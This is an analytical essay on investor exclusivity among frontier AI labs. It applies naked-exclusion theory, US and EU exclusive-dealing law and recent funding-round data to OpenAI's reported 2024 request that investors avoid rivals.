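The same reasoning applies to capital, illustrated here with invented figures. An entrant needs $10 billion to build its first large model and can do nothing with less. Ten investors can each supply up to $2 billion, and each would make $0.3 billion more by backing the entrant than by using the money elsewhere. An established lab wants them to sign a binding promise not to invest in the entrant.

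The entrant needs $10 billion, which takes five of the ten investors. If the lab signs five to exclusivity, the other five can still supply that amount, so the lab must sign six to leave the entrant with only $8 billion. How much an investor loses by signing depends on how many of the other nine sign.

| How many of the other nine sign | Can the entrant still raise $10 billion? | What this investor loses by signing |
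|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | Yes, whatever this investor does | Up to $0.3 billion |
| Five | Only if this investor refuses | $0.3 billion |
| Six or more | No | Nothing |

An investor who expects six others to sign would accept a trivial favour, such as a slightly larger allocation in the lab's next round. All ten may therefore sign, although they would all have done better if they had all refused. But if each expects the others to refuse, nobody signs for a trivial favour and the entrant gets its money. Both outcomes are stable because no investor can do better by changing its decision alone.

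The lab can also remove the doubt by paying investors to sign. No investor can lose more than $0.3 billion by signing, so the lab can sign the six it needs for at most $1.8 billion (6 × 0.3). With fifty such investors, it would have to bind 46 to leave the entrant with only $8 billion. That could cost up to $13.8 billion, more than the entrant was trying to raise. With *N* investors of this size, the lab must bind *N* − 4, so its maximum cost rises by $0.3 billion with each additional investor.

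Even with fifty investors, exclusion would cost almost nothing if each expected the others to sign. But 46 separate firms seem less likely to all expect this, and if a few large funds doubted that the others would sign, they could finance the entrant.

The lab can improve its chances by approaching investors one at a time. Suppose keeping the entrant out is worth $2 billion to the lab, enough to pay for six signatures. The first investor knows that if it refuses, the lab can still buy six signatures from the remaining nine investors. Refusing would achieve nothing, so it signs for a token sum. The lab now needs only five of the remaining nine, which leaves the next investor in an even weaker position. The lab may pay almost nothing to any of them.

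Rasmusen and colleagues showed that this can work even when full compensation would cost more than the monopolist would gain. In their example, a monopolist needs 90 of 100 customers to sign, which would cost 1,260 at full compensation, and it would gain only 1,000. Suppose it has already paid 70 of them 14 each and can't recover that money. Signing 20 more would cost 280 and earn it a further 300 from the 30 remaining customers, so it will go ahead. Customers can foresee this from the start, so even the early ones have no reason to hold out.

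Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston refined the theory in 2000, showing that the cost of exclusion depends heavily on whether the monopolist can make different offers to different customers. In the $10 billion example, a lab that had to offer all ten investors the same terms would need $3 billion to be certain of success. If it can pay six of them and ignore the other four, it needs $1.8 billion. A lab that decides each investor's allocation separately can easily make unequal offers.

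Several economists have tested these predictions by giving volunteers the roles of buyers and sellers. In *Naked Exclusion*, an experiment that shares its title with the original theory, Landeo and Spier (2009) found that letting buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely if the seller had to make them equal offers. When buyers could talk, exclusion was more likely if the seller could make unequal offers. The working-paper version also reported that secret offers weakened the seller's power. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) found that sellers excluded their rival significantly more often when they approached buyers in turn than when they approached them all at once.

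Venture investors talk to each other constantly and often invest together, which should help them resist a lab's demand for exclusivity. The lab can make that harder by giving them only a few days to accept. It could also in principle exclude a rival without the agreement among investors that xAI had trouble proving, because each investor only has to expect the others to sign.

In their reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen and colleagues accepted that exclusion usually costs too much to be worthwhile and said that it can be profitable only under limited conditions. One condition is that a newcomer cannot operate on a small scale, which seems true of a frontier lab.

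The theory also assumes that investors keep their promises. Reporters described OpenAI's request as non-binding, so an investor that agreed to it could still back a rival that offered a good enough deal.

### When a rival depends on its next round

A lab can also hurt a rival that has already raised money if the rival will soon need more. Investors usually supply money in stages and threaten to stop if results are poor, which gives managers a reason to work hard and spend carefully. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, pointed out that this threat also gives competitors a reason to damage a company's results, so that its investors stop funding it.

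The competitor has to weigh the cost of this against the expected gain. Suppose an established lab can spend $1 billion on price cuts that raise a young rival's chance of missing its targets from 30% to 60%. If the rival misses them, its investors will withdraw, and its exit is worth $5 billion to the established lab. The price cuts add 30 percentage points to the chance of exit, so their expected benefit is $1.5 billion (0.3 × $5 billion), which exceeds their $1 billion cost.

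If the investors were instead known to renew their funding half the time after a bad year, the expected benefit would fall to $0.75 billion and the price cuts would no longer be profitable. But the rival's managers would have less to fear from a bad year of their own making. Investors often cannot tell whether price cuts or poor management caused a bad year, and a contract that distinguished between them would be hard to enforce. Bolton and Scharfstein concluded that the best contract is a compromise between discouraging attacks and keeping managers disciplined.

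An exclusivity request can make such an attack more effective. A rival whose investors withdraw may survive if others replace them, but those others may have promised not to invest in it. The request need not cover most of the market, because a company that has just missed its targets has few willing backers. Sevuk made a related argument in a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, showing how conditional rebates can shut out an entrant that must grow large and cannot easily raise money.

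A lab may be able to discourage its investors from funding rivals without asking for exclusivity. Cestone and White (2003), in *Anticompetitive Financial Contracting*, modelled an established company that deters new competitors through the kind of claim it gives its investors. A shareholder loses money if a competitor does well, and so has a reason not to finance it, whereas a lender with a safe loan is repaid either way.

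Suppose a fund owns 2% of an established lab, and a new lab would reduce the established lab's value by $20 billion. The fund would lose $0.4 billion on its shares and make $0.3 billion from backing the newcomer, so it would prefer that the newcomer never started. But if others will finance the newcomer anyway, the fund will lose the $0.4 billion whether or not it invests, so it is better off investing and making the $0.3 billion. Consistent with this, Cestone and White found the effect stronger where financiers compete less.

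### Where capital differs from customers

A customer normally buys only what it can use, but an investor can raise more money to invest. In the $10 billion example, the four unbound investors could fund the entrant by contributing $2.5 billion each, perhaps by raising money from others through special-purpose vehicles. The lab would then have spent up to $1.8 billion without stopping the entrant from getting funded.

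An entrant may also need only one large backer. The theory for customers assumes that each customer is too small to support a newcomer alone, but a cloud company or a sovereign wealth fund may be able to supply the entire $10 billion. If even one such backer is free to invest, the established lab gains nothing by binding the others. Exclusivity therefore threatens an entrant most when the entrant needs a lot of money, few investors can supply it, and those few already depend on the established lab for something they want.

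Refusals can do more damage in capital markets than in product markets. A shop can buy from a new supplier without caring who else does, but investors must guess whether a young lab will succeed, and they watch each other for clues. If three well-known funds turn the lab down because they promised a leading lab not to back it, a fourth may think they found something wrong with it. The entrant could then fail to raise $10 billion even though the leading lab had bound fewer than six of the ten investors. Making the promise public would weaken this effect, because other investors could attribute the refusals to it. Being on the leading lab's list of excluded rivals might also suggest that the leader takes the newcomer seriously.

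The theory also treats entry as all or nothing, whereas a lab with few willing investors may still raise the money at a lower valuation. With plenty of bidders, an entrant might raise $10 billion at a post-money valuation of $100 billion, giving up 10% of the company. With few bidders, it might have to accept a valuation of $50 billion and give up 20%. It would survive, but its founders would own less and it would have less room to sell shares in later rounds.

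A lower price also makes the entrant a better bargain for investors. If each investor now stands to gain $0.6 billion from backing it, the most the lab may have to pay for six signatures doubles to $3.6 billion, and investors will find its non-binding requests harder to honour. An attempt at exclusion may therefore undermine itself, provided investors believe the entrant is worth backing.

### Telling protection from exclusion

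Outsiders can rarely establish why a lab wanted to limit its investors, but they can compare the terms with what protecting secrets or starving a rival would require. The most useful term to check is whether investors may still hold passive stakes in rivals. A fund with no board seat at a rival and no influence over its decisions has few ways to use another lab's secrets there, so a lab that only wants to protect its secrets can allow such a stake. A lab that wants to starve the rival of capital would object to a passive $2 billion investment as much as to any other investment of that size. On this point, the terms in Altman's sworn account are consistent with protecting secrets.

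The penalty for backing a rival also helps show whether a lab is protecting its secrets or trying to limit the rival's capital. If the lab stops sending the investor confidential reports, it closes the route by which its secrets could leak, so it doesn't also need to exclude the investor from the funding round. Exclusion would also punish a fund that had never seen a confidential document. The distinction is less clear for a large shareholder that relies on the reports, because the threat of losing them could also deter it from funding a rival.

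Some lists may include companies that do not compete with the lab. Fear of leaks is a poor explanation for listing such a company, because Asker and Ljungqvist found that large companies were indifferent to sharing a bank until they began to compete. A wish to deprive the company of capital would not obviously explain it either, unless the lab expected to compete with it later. Perplexity and Glean are hard to classify for this reason. The omission of a serious competitor that does not need outside investors can also be revealing. However, Google's absence from the five companies that Reuters named is consistent with both explanations, because few investors in a private funding round have any influence at Google.

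Finally, secrets go out of date. A lab's plans for its next model are worth little to a competitor once the model is on sale, so a protective limit can end some months after the investor last received confidential information. A promise that still bound a fund years after it had sold its shares would be hard to justify as a way to protect secrets. But even three months may be enough to stop a rival if it has to raise its $10 billion during those months.

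## How exclusive-dealing law would treat a limit on investors

xAI's boycott claim ran into trouble in 2025 because it needed evidence of an agreement among competitors. A claim of exclusive dealing does not. It concerns an arrangement under which one trading partner agrees not to deal with another's rivals, and American courts have judged such arrangements in petrol, coal, artificial teeth and internet search. A lab that objected to limits a competitor had placed on its investors would have to persuade a court to treat capital in the same way.

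### Why the Clayton Act's own rule does not fit

Section 3 of the Clayton Act restricts sales made on condition that the buyer avoid the seller's competitors. At first sight it seems to fit a funding round, because a lab sells shares and an exclusivity request discourages the buyer from buying a rival's.

The Clayton Act's exclusive-dealing section is hard to apply to a limit on investors because shares are not goods. The U.S. Code's *Sale, etc., on agreement not to use goods of competitor* (2024) applies to "goods, wares, merchandise, machinery, supplies, or other commodities". In Justia's copy of the text, the clause about competitors' products repeats the list. Courts have generally confined the section to physical products. In *Baum v. Investors Diversified Services* (1969), a federal appeals court held that mutual-fund shares were not commodities under a neighbouring section of the Act,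 and courts would probably treat shares in a lab the same way.

The plaintiff would therefore have to sue under the Sherman Act or persuade the FTC to sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A claim under Section 2 of the Sherman Act would not require an agreement with investors, but the defendant must have monopoly power or come dangerously close to it.

Section 5 of the FTC Act reaches further. In *FTC v. Motion Picture Advertising Service* (1953), four companies that made advertising films had exclusive contracts with about three-quarters of the cinemas available to show such films. The Supreme Court let the FTC limit these contracts to one year. If several labs each had exclusive agreements with their investors, the FTC could make a similar argument about the combined effect of those agreements on a new lab.

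### How courts came to measure foreclosure

In *Standard Stations* (1949), Standard Oil of California required nearly 6,000 independent petrol stations to buy all their petrol from it. Those stations accounted for 6.7% of the petrol sold in seven western states. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was enough to violate Section 3, since the other large refiners had similar contracts. It did not require proof that competition had suffered.

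The Court adopted a fuller test in *Tampa Electric* (1961). A Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new plant from one supplier for 20 years. The supplier backed out, saying the contract was illegal. The lower courts looked at coal use in peninsular Florida, where the plant would be a very large customer. The Supreme Court looked instead at the region whose roughly 700 producers could have supplied the plant. The contract covered less than 1% of that market, and the Court upheld it.

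Since *Tampa Electric*, courts have defined the market, worked out what share of it the arrangement closes to competitors, and then considered the probable effect on competition. The share required depends partly on which section of the Sherman Act applies. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit said that plaintiffs usually need to show about 40% or 50% under Section 1, but that a smaller share can be enough against a monopolist under Section 2.

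| Case | Who faced the limit | Share foreclosed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard Stations* (1949) | Independent petrol stations | 6.7% of petrol sales | Often year to year | Unlawful |
| *Tampa Electric* (1961) | One power company | Under 1% of coal | 20 years | Lawful |
| *Omega v. Gilbarco* (1997) | Distributors of petrol pumps | About 38% | One year, with a 60-day exit | Lawful |
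| *Microsoft* (2001) | 14 of the 15 largest internet access providers in North America, among others | No single figure | Varied | Unlawful |
| *Dentsply* (2005) | Dealers in artificial teeth | No single figure; Dentsply had 75–80% of sales | None: dealers bought order by order | Unlawful |
| *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* (2012) | All four North American makers of heavy trucks | About 85% | At least five years | Unlawful |
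| *McWane v. FTC* (2015) | Distributors of iron pipe fittings | The two largest had about 60% of distribution | No fixed term | Unlawful |

In *Microsoft*, the appeals court also held that a company can break Section 2 even when its rival has other ways to reach users. Microsoft feared that Netscape's web browser would make its Windows operating system less important, so it paid or pressed internet access providers to promote its own browser instead. Netscape could still reach users by download or by posting them discs, but the court found a violation because Microsoft had kept it out of the cheapest and most effective channels.

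### Short terms and unwritten exclusivity

Judges disagree about how much a short contract matters. Gilbarco, the leading American maker of petrol pumps, would supply only distributors that sold no competing pumps. In *Omega*, a jury found against Gilbarco, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the verdict. Any distributor could leave on 60 days' notice, so a rival with a better offer could compete for all of them, and manufacturers could sell directly to petrol stations. The Seventh Circuit had gone further in *Roland Machinery v. Dresser* (1984), presuming exclusive contracts lawful if a party can end them in less than a year.

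The Third Circuit paid more attention to whether dealers would actually leave. Dentsply's dealers had no long-term contracts and could drop the company after any order. But Dentsply refused to supply dealers that added a competitor's artificial teeth, and no sensible dealer would give up the maker of three-quarters of the teeth sold for one with a small share. The court therefore held the policy illegal.

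In *McWane*, the only maker of certain American-made pipe fittings faced a new competitor, Star. McWane wrote to distributors that if they bought from Star, they might lose their rebates and go without McWane's products for up to 12 weeks. Star still won roughly a tenth of the market, but the Eleventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding against McWane, partly because Star had sold too little to justify buying its own foundry and had to rely on less efficient suppliers. A lab that raised some money, but too little to reserve a data centre, could make a similar argument.

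An arrangement can also be exclusive in practice even when the contract leaves some room for rivals. Eaton, which made most of the transmissions for heavy trucks, gave truck makers rebates if they bought between 70% and 97.5% of their transmissions from it. The Third Circuit called this exclusive dealing in substance because no truck maker could do without Eaton as a supplier, although Eaton argued that the rebates were discounts.

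The disagreement matters for OpenAI because xAI sued in California, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the trial court. In *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld discounts for hospitals that bought most of their medical sensors from one company, because a hospital could give up the discount at any time and buy from someone else. According to Altman's sworn account, an OpenAI investor could likewise give up its confidential reports and take a larger role at a rival.

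### The Google search decisions

The most recent major ruling on exclusive contracts came in August 2024, when Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had broken Section 2 by using such contracts to keep its monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. Google had paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks to make its search engine the default, spending $26.3 billion on this in 2021.

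The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) recounts that Judge Mehta found Google's contracts exclusive, even though its partners could in theory have promoted other search engines. Few users change a default, and phone makers that declined Google's terms would have given up more revenue than they could afford to lose. The contracts covered about half of all U.S. search queries and 45% of the market for text advertisements. They ran for years and were hard to end, and partners renewed them without seriously considering Google's rivals.

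Mehta also found that the contracts had discouraged investment in search. The start-up Neeva raised enough money to build its own search engine and could answer 60% of queries without help, but it could not reach enough users and closed within four years of its launch. Venture capitalists came to regard search as a "no fly zone". A dominant company can therefore cut a rival's funding without asking investors for anything, by blocking access to the customers who would have made the investment profitable.

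In September 2025, Mehta set out the remedy in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome browser, Google Assistant and Gemini AI app. Google may not forbid a partner to carry a rival's generative AI product, and it may not make revenue payments depend on keeping its own products in place for more than a year. Google had offered to accept limits on its AI products, and Mehta thought the limits were needed to stop it from using "the same anticompetitive playbook" for AI that it had used for search.

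He also made AI companies eligible for some of Google's search data because he considered them its most likely challengers. But he allowed Google to keep paying for default status. He thought a ban could badly hurt companies such as the browser maker Mozilla, which depends on Google's money. He also refused to make Google give advance notice of small investments in AI companies, since no investment had been part of the illegal conduct. The judgment does not address exclusivity between a lab and its investors.

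One of Mehta's findings would nevertheless help a lab accused of cutting off a competitor's funding. He found that generative AI companies "have access to a lot of capital", relying on an expert for Google, OpenAI's announcement that it had raised $40 billion, and Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion in OpenAI. The money flowing into AI was one reason he gave for not banning Google's payments. *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*, from Tech Policy Press, objected that the decision rested mainly on OpenAI's announcement.

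The objection has some force in a dispute about investors. OpenAI's fundraising shows that investors will finance the best-known lab, but a newcomer could still find it very hard to raise money. Mehta did mention one smaller company, Perplexity, whose valuation rose from $1 billion in spring 2024 to $9 billion that December. But Perplexity starts from models that other companies have trained, so it needs far less capital than a frontier lab. Mehta was also deciding how to open the search market, so he had no reason to examine who can lead a $10 billion round.

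### The appeal

Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026), and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The contract restrictions took effect on 3 February, but as of May Google had not been required to share any data because the committee overseeing the data sharing had not settled the terms, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026).

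Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose the best search engine and that this is "what competition on the merits looks like", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government and the states want the appeals court to restrict Google's payments more than Mehta did, and the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a research and advocacy group, supports them. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google could otherwise use the profits of its past conduct to buy future defaults. The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

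Two of the disputed points would matter to investors. Google argues that a contract cannot be exclusive if it lets the other party deal with rivals. If the D.C. Circuit agrees, a lab that allows its investors passive stakes in competitors will have a strong defence. The judges must also decide how closely a plaintiff has to connect the contracts to the monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice says the conduct need only reasonably appear capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly, while some of Google's supporters want proof that the result would have been different without the conduct. A lab that sued a rival could rarely prove that investors would have funded it if the rival had not objected. The decision will not bind the courts in California, though they would probably take note of it.

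### Applying the test to capital

A plaintiff suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act must first show that investors agreed to something. A signed promise would be enough. An investor who hears a request, makes no reply and then avoids xAI may have decided on its own not to annoy OpenAI. Under *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a company may also announce the terms on which it will deal and refuse to deal with anyone who ignores them, as long as it does not seek their agreement.

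Section 2 avoids this difficulty but requires market power. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, OpenAI put its own share of the US market at about 85% in December 2024, two months after its request to investors, with Gemini at 7% and Anthropic's Claude at 3%. Google's estimates from March 2025 gave ChatGPT 1.2 billion daily queries, which was 71% of the combined total for ChatGPT and five competitors. The competitors together had about 495 million.

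Courts often infer monopoly power from shares like these, but only if something prevents competitors from taking customers away. Mehta found the generative AI market highly competitive, with many new entrants and no model far ahead for long. These shares also cover only chatbots used by the public, and could be very different in a market that included coding tools and the sale of models to businesses.

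**Relevant market.** A case about investors involves two markets: the market for capital, where the loss of funding would occur, and the market for AI models, where competition would be harmed. To define the market for capital, a court would ask which kinds of funding a lab can reasonably substitute for one another. A dollar buys the same chips whoever supplies it, which favours defining the market broadly. But cloud companies may want the lab to spend the money on their servers, and a lab too young to list its shares can't raise money from public investors.

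A plaintiff could also argue for a narrow market of investors able to lead a large round. Mehta put general search engines and specialised sites such as Expedia in different markets because he treated them as complements, which people use together. Lead investors and those who follow them are complements in much the same sense, because followers usually wait until a lead has set the price. A lab that loses every possible lead investor may therefore be unable to raise money from followers, however much they have.

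The share foreclosed depends heavily on the choice of market, as three transactions from 2026 show. OpenAI's March round raised $122 billion, of which Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion and others $12 billion. Anthropic's Series H raised $65 billion, with $15 billion from cloud companies and $50 billion from others. Anthropic's share offering then raised $81.3 billion from the public.

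The narrow market excludes those corporate investors' money, leaving $62 billion (12 + 50). The published figures do not separate large venture funds from the asset managers and sovereign funds that invested beside them, so the calculation treats the whole amount as coming from large venture funds. The broad market includes all three transactions, or $268.3 billion (122 + 65 + 81.3). Both measures use investors' recent spending to estimate what they could supply to a rival.

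Suppose OpenAI had obtained a binding promise of exclusivity from every investor behind its $12 billion, though there is no evidence that it did. Some of those investors probably also supplied part of Anthropic's $50 billion, and the promise would have made that money unavailable to rivals as well. The middle row assumes that they supplied $20 billion of the $50 billion.

| Investors bound | Money they supplied | Share of narrow market | Share of broad market |
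|---|---|---|---|
| Those behind OpenAI's $12 billion, with no stake in Anthropic's round | $12 billion | 19% | 4% |
| The same investors, if they also supplied $20 billion to Anthropic | $32 billion | 52% | 12% |
| All those behind both the $12 billion and the $50 billion | $62 billion | 100% | 23% |

In the broad market, even a limit on all of these investors would foreclose well under the 40% that courts usually look for under Section 1. In the narrow market, a single lab's limit could foreclose more than 50% if its backers were also its competitor's main backers. Leaving out the $35 billion that Amazon promised only on certain conditions would raise each broad-market figure by less than four percentage points.

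A smaller share might be enough against a monopolist. The U.S. Department of Justice argues in its appeal that Google's contracts with Android phone makers and mobile networks would be illegal even on their own, although they foreclosed as little as 19.4% of the search market. That is about the same as the 19% in the first row.

Counting lead investors gives another estimate of foreclosure. Four firms led Series H and six more co-led it. A lab that bound six of these ten would have foreclosed 60% of them, the same proportion as in *McWane*. This estimate gives equal weight to firms of very different sizes and leaves out others that could have led the round.

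**Duration.** An investor may find it harder to leave an exclusive arrangement than the distributors in *Omega*, who could give 60 days' notice and start buying pumps elsewhere. The investor has already paid for its shares and may have to wait years to sell them. If its promise lasts as long as it holds the shares, the promise could bind a venture fund for most of the fund's ten-year life. A court would have good reason to treat that as a long contract even if the document gave no end date.

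If the only penalty for backing a rival is the loss of confidential reports, the investor can leave whenever it likes, as the hospitals in *Allied Orthopedic* could. The plaintiff might reply that a few months are enough to ruin a funding round, but a court would want to see a round that failed, or one that closed late and on worse terms.

A lab accused of exclusion would argue that its rivals can raise money elsewhere, from cloud companies, sovereign funds, lenders or the stock market. Under *Microsoft* and *Dentsply*, these sources count only if a rival can use them in practice. A rival with a working product and large revenue plainly can, but a team with a research plan and no revenue can argue much more convincingly that a stock-market listing is not a practical alternative. A cloud company may also already have a large stake in the leading lab.

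**Effect on competition.** A lab that sued would have to show that losing an investor harmed competition in the market, not just the lab itself. It would need to prove that it bought fewer chips, trained a weaker model or released it later, and that customers then paid more or had a poorer choice. The government's case against Google followed a similar chain, in which rivals lost queries, then data, then quality. The government had a ten-week trial and internal documents to prove it, and Google's share of US searches had grown from 80% in 2009 to about 89% in 2020. AI labs, by contrast, have been overtaking one another every few months, so a plaintiff would find it harder to show that one lab's loss of an investor affected customers.

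If the plaintiff made its initial case, the lab would have to justify its limit. Protecting confidential plans is a legitimate aim, and the judge in xAI's case thought it a possible reason for such a limit. The lab would still need evidence that the limit served that aim. Google lost on this point because it could not show that its claimed benefits, such as better browsers and more secure phones, required exclusivity.

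The plaintiff could then point to a less restrictive way to protect secrets, such as no longer sending the investor confidential reports. A fund could also assign different partners to each lab and bar them from sharing files, although a small firm whose partners decide on every investment together may not be able to do this convincingly. If either measure would work, the lab's justification for a broader ban would probably fail.

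### A weak case and a stronger one

An exclusive-dealing claim over OpenAI's 2024 request looks weak on the public evidence. The reported request was not binding, and xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors. The Ninth Circuit has twice rejected challenges to arrangements that the other party could leave easily. xAI's best reply would be to argue, citing *Dentsply* and *McWane*, that investors complied because they could not risk losing access to the most sought-after shares in AI. To prove this, xAI would need investors to testify that they had turned xAI down for that reason.

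The claim would be much stronger if a lab with a lasting lead in AI models obtained written promises from most of the firms able to lead a large funding round. Suppose six of ten such firms promised not to back any competitor while they held the lab's shares, even with a passive stake, and a new lab then failed to find a lead investor. The plaintiff could point to an agreement, a foreclosed share of 60% in a plausible market, a duration of several years and an identifiable victim. The lab could justify very little of the restriction as protecting its secrets.

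Even so, the defendant could win by persuading the court to use the broad market. If a sovereign fund or cloud company could have financed the new lab alone, that would be strong evidence for the broad market, as the 700 coal producers were in *Tampa Electric*. The new lab would have to show that it had approached such investors and explain why they refused.

### Exclusivity under EU law

EU law would treat some of these points differently. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. It has no exception for shares. A regulator also need not prove an agreement, so whether a request is binding would matter less than in a Section 1 case. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), the EU's highest court held that a dominant supplier generally breaks this rule by committing customers to buy all or most of what they need from it,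 even if the customers asked for the arrangement.

The court has since moved closer to the American approach. In *Intel* (2017), it held that if a dominant company offers evidence that its exclusivity payments could not shut out an equally efficient competitor, the European Commission must examine the share of the market the payments covered, their terms and duration, and whether the company had a strategy to exclude competitors. The Commission eventually lost that case in 2024, along with the €1.06 billion fine it had imposed. *Unilever Italia* (2023) extended the 2017 reasoning to exclusivity clauses in contracts with distributors.

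A lab would also have to be dominant. EU courts have presumed dominance at a stable market share of 50% since *AKZO* (1991), a lower threshold than American courts normally use for monopoly power. A leading lab might be dominant in chatbots, but it is hardly dominant as a buyer of capital, because it competes with every other company for money. *AKZO* may help a plaintiff here too, because the court held that the company had committed an abuse by attacking a competitor in one market to protect its dominant position in another.

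## Which labs raised money after the request

Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the three companies on the reported list that were building large models, have all raised billions of dollars since OpenAI made its request in October 2024. Investors have had more than two years to honour or ignore the request, and the rivals' fundraising suggests that OpenAI did not starve them of capital.

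### The main funding rounds

The table also includes two labs founded after the request. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs about a year later.

| Lab | Date | Raised | Valuation | Lead or main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital |
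| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |
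| Anthropic | November 2026 | $117.6 billion | $1.1–1.5 trillion | Stock market; seven chip and cloud companies |
| xAI | December 2024 | $6 billion | About $45–50 billion | Fidelity, MGX, Sequoia and others |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion | Valor, Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign fund and others |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | June 2026 | $75 billion | About $1.7 trillion | Stock market |
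| SSI | April 2025 | $2 billion | About $32 billion | Greenoaks |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1 billion | $4.5 billion | Cathay Innovation and others |

These are the main rounds and exclude loans, employees' share sales and investments that cloud and chip companies made between rounds. The valuations for xAI and SSI are press estimates. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and valued itself at $1.25 trillion after the deal, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). SpaceX also spends money on rockets and satellites, so its $75 billion is not all for AI.

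Excluding money raised on the stock market, the three rivals raised $139.5 billion in these rounds, and Anthropic raised $111.5 billion of that. OpenAI raised $162 billion in its two later rounds. OpenAI's request did not prevent its strongest competitors from raising capital.

The early rounds are better evidence of the request's effect than the much larger later ones. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* that by May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year and demand for its shares was "relentless". Investors reportedly found OpenAI's shares less attractive by then, so the risk of missing its next round would have deterred few of them. In late 2024, OpenAI's shares were among the most sought-after in the world, so funds had much more reason to do as it asked.

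xAI announced its $6 billion round less than three months after the request. SSI raised $2 billion about six months after it, with no product on sale. SSI is the more telling case, because its investors could not point to any revenue and it was exactly the sort of young lab that a shortage of willing backers should hurt most. But its founder, Ilya Sutskever, was one of the best-known researchers in the field, and few new labs have that advantage.

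### Whether OpenAI's own backers complied

Some investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round soon funded a company on the list. Three of them, Fidelity, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Nvidia, were among the backers xAI named in December 2024. Fidelity already owned part of xAI, and the request reportedly did not affect existing stakes. xAI had not named MGX or Nvidia as investors in its previous round.

Other participants in OpenAI's round later backed Anthropic too. Altimeter was one of the four leads of Anthropic's May 2026 round. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and Nvidia committed $10 billion, according to Nolan. Fidelity and MGX also took leading roles in Anthropic's rounds.

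Most of these investors had little to fear from OpenAI. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI needs, MGX invests for a state, and Fidelity is one of the largest asset managers. A medium-sized venture firm hoping for shares in OpenAI's next round was in a weaker position. The only refusal that xAI described to the court came from a venture investor. The request may therefore have influenced smaller firms while the largest ignored it, but xAI's single second-hand account is weak evidence for that.

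### How many investors own shares in both labs

TechCrunch counted at least a dozen OpenAI backers in Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026. In June, WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides* used PitchBook data to count about 90 shared investors, or about 42% of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's. At least 13 of the 31 investors Anthropic had named in its May round also owned part of OpenAI. In September, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a PitchBook count of at least 95 shared investors.

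These counts are a poor measure of how many investors went against OpenAI's wishes. PitchBook's lists include firms that bought shares second-hand, from employees or early backers, and OpenAI may never have asked those firms for anything. Others may have invested in Anthropic before they bought into OpenAI. But the totals may also be too low, since WIRED found that PitchBook's list for OpenAI left out a few investors, including Amazon.

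The counts also weight every investor equally, so Amazon and a fund with $5 million in both labs each count as one shared investor. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of either lab the shared investors own.

Tom Nicholas, a historian of venture capital at Harvard Business School, told WIRED that few investors seem convinced that one lab will win the whole market, or that they know which lab would. Investing in both is a sensible response to that uncertainty. Several firms refused to discuss their reasons, and the few that would talk asked for anonymity to protect their relationships in the industry. Their caution fits with xAI's failure to find any investor willing to give the court a declaration.

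### Who paid for the safety-focused labs

Anthropic and SSI both say that reducing the risks of AI is a main reason they exist. Such a lab might find it harder to raise money than its competitors do, because it may one day put safety ahead of profit. It also has more reason to worry about who its investors are.

Much of Anthropic's early money came from people who shared its concerns about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on the subject, led its first round in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX provided most of the money in the next round. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Spark Capital led a round in 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined Anthropic's board.

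By 2025 and 2026, the lead investors were large venture firms, asset managers and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC. Few people who worry about AI risk can invest a billion dollars, so a lab that needs tens of billions has to raise most of it from investors who mainly want a return. Exclusivity requests worsen this problem for a safety-focused lab if they further shrink the small group of suitable backers.

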